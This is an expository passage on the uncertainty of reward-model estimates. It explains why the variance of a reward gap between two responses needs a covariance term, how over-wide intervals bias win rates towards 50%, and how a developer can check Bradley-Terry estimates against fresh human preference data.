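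A single response's reward is harder to interpret. In a linear model without a constant, it is the gap in reward between that response and a hypothetical one whose features are all zero. The developer can be very uncertain about this gap even if they know the gap between two real responses precisely.

The variance of a gap must therefore take into account that both rewards come from the same fitted weights. With V the variance matrix of θ̂ and φ_A and φ_B the two feature vectors, the correct variance is

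φ_A′Vφ_A + φ_B′Vφ_B − 2φ_A′Vφ_B.

In their 2025 paper, Liu and colleagues leave out the last term because two different language models wrote the responses independently. But the errors in the two estimated rewards are still dependent, since both come from θ̂. In one of their examples, two film reviews have estimated rewards of 0.494 and 0.472, and the interval for the gap runs from −1.14 to 1.18. If the two estimates are equally precise and their errors have a correlation of 0.9, the correct interval runs from about −0.34 to 0.39.

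Liu and colleagues applied these intervals to responses from two language models on 805 prompts and counted a tie whenever the interval contained zero. The resulting win rate was 50.4%, which means one model had six more wins than losses. Intervals that are too wide turn some real wins and losses into ties, which pulls the win rate towards 50%. They present the comparison to illustrate the method, not to judge the two models.

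For a named pair, the developer can also define the target without a reward model, as the log-odds that a person from a specified population prefers A to B on that prompt. This value exists even if the Bradley-Terry model is wrong, but the model's interval may miss it. In the worked example, the estimate under the D-optimal rule is 0.549, while the true gap is 0.847.

She can check for such errors with fresh answers. For example, she could pick 50 pairs at random before looking at the model's estimates and collect 100 answers on each from different people. For a near-tie, the log-odds estimated directly from the 100 answers have a standard error of 0.2. She divides the difference between the model's estimate and the direct estimate by their combined standard error. If the model's intervals are right, this ratio should exceed 1.96 in absolute value for about two or three of the 50 pairs. The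 count can vary more than it would for 50 independent tests, because all the model's estimates share the same θ̂. The check can also miss a small bias, because the direct estimates are fairly noisy.
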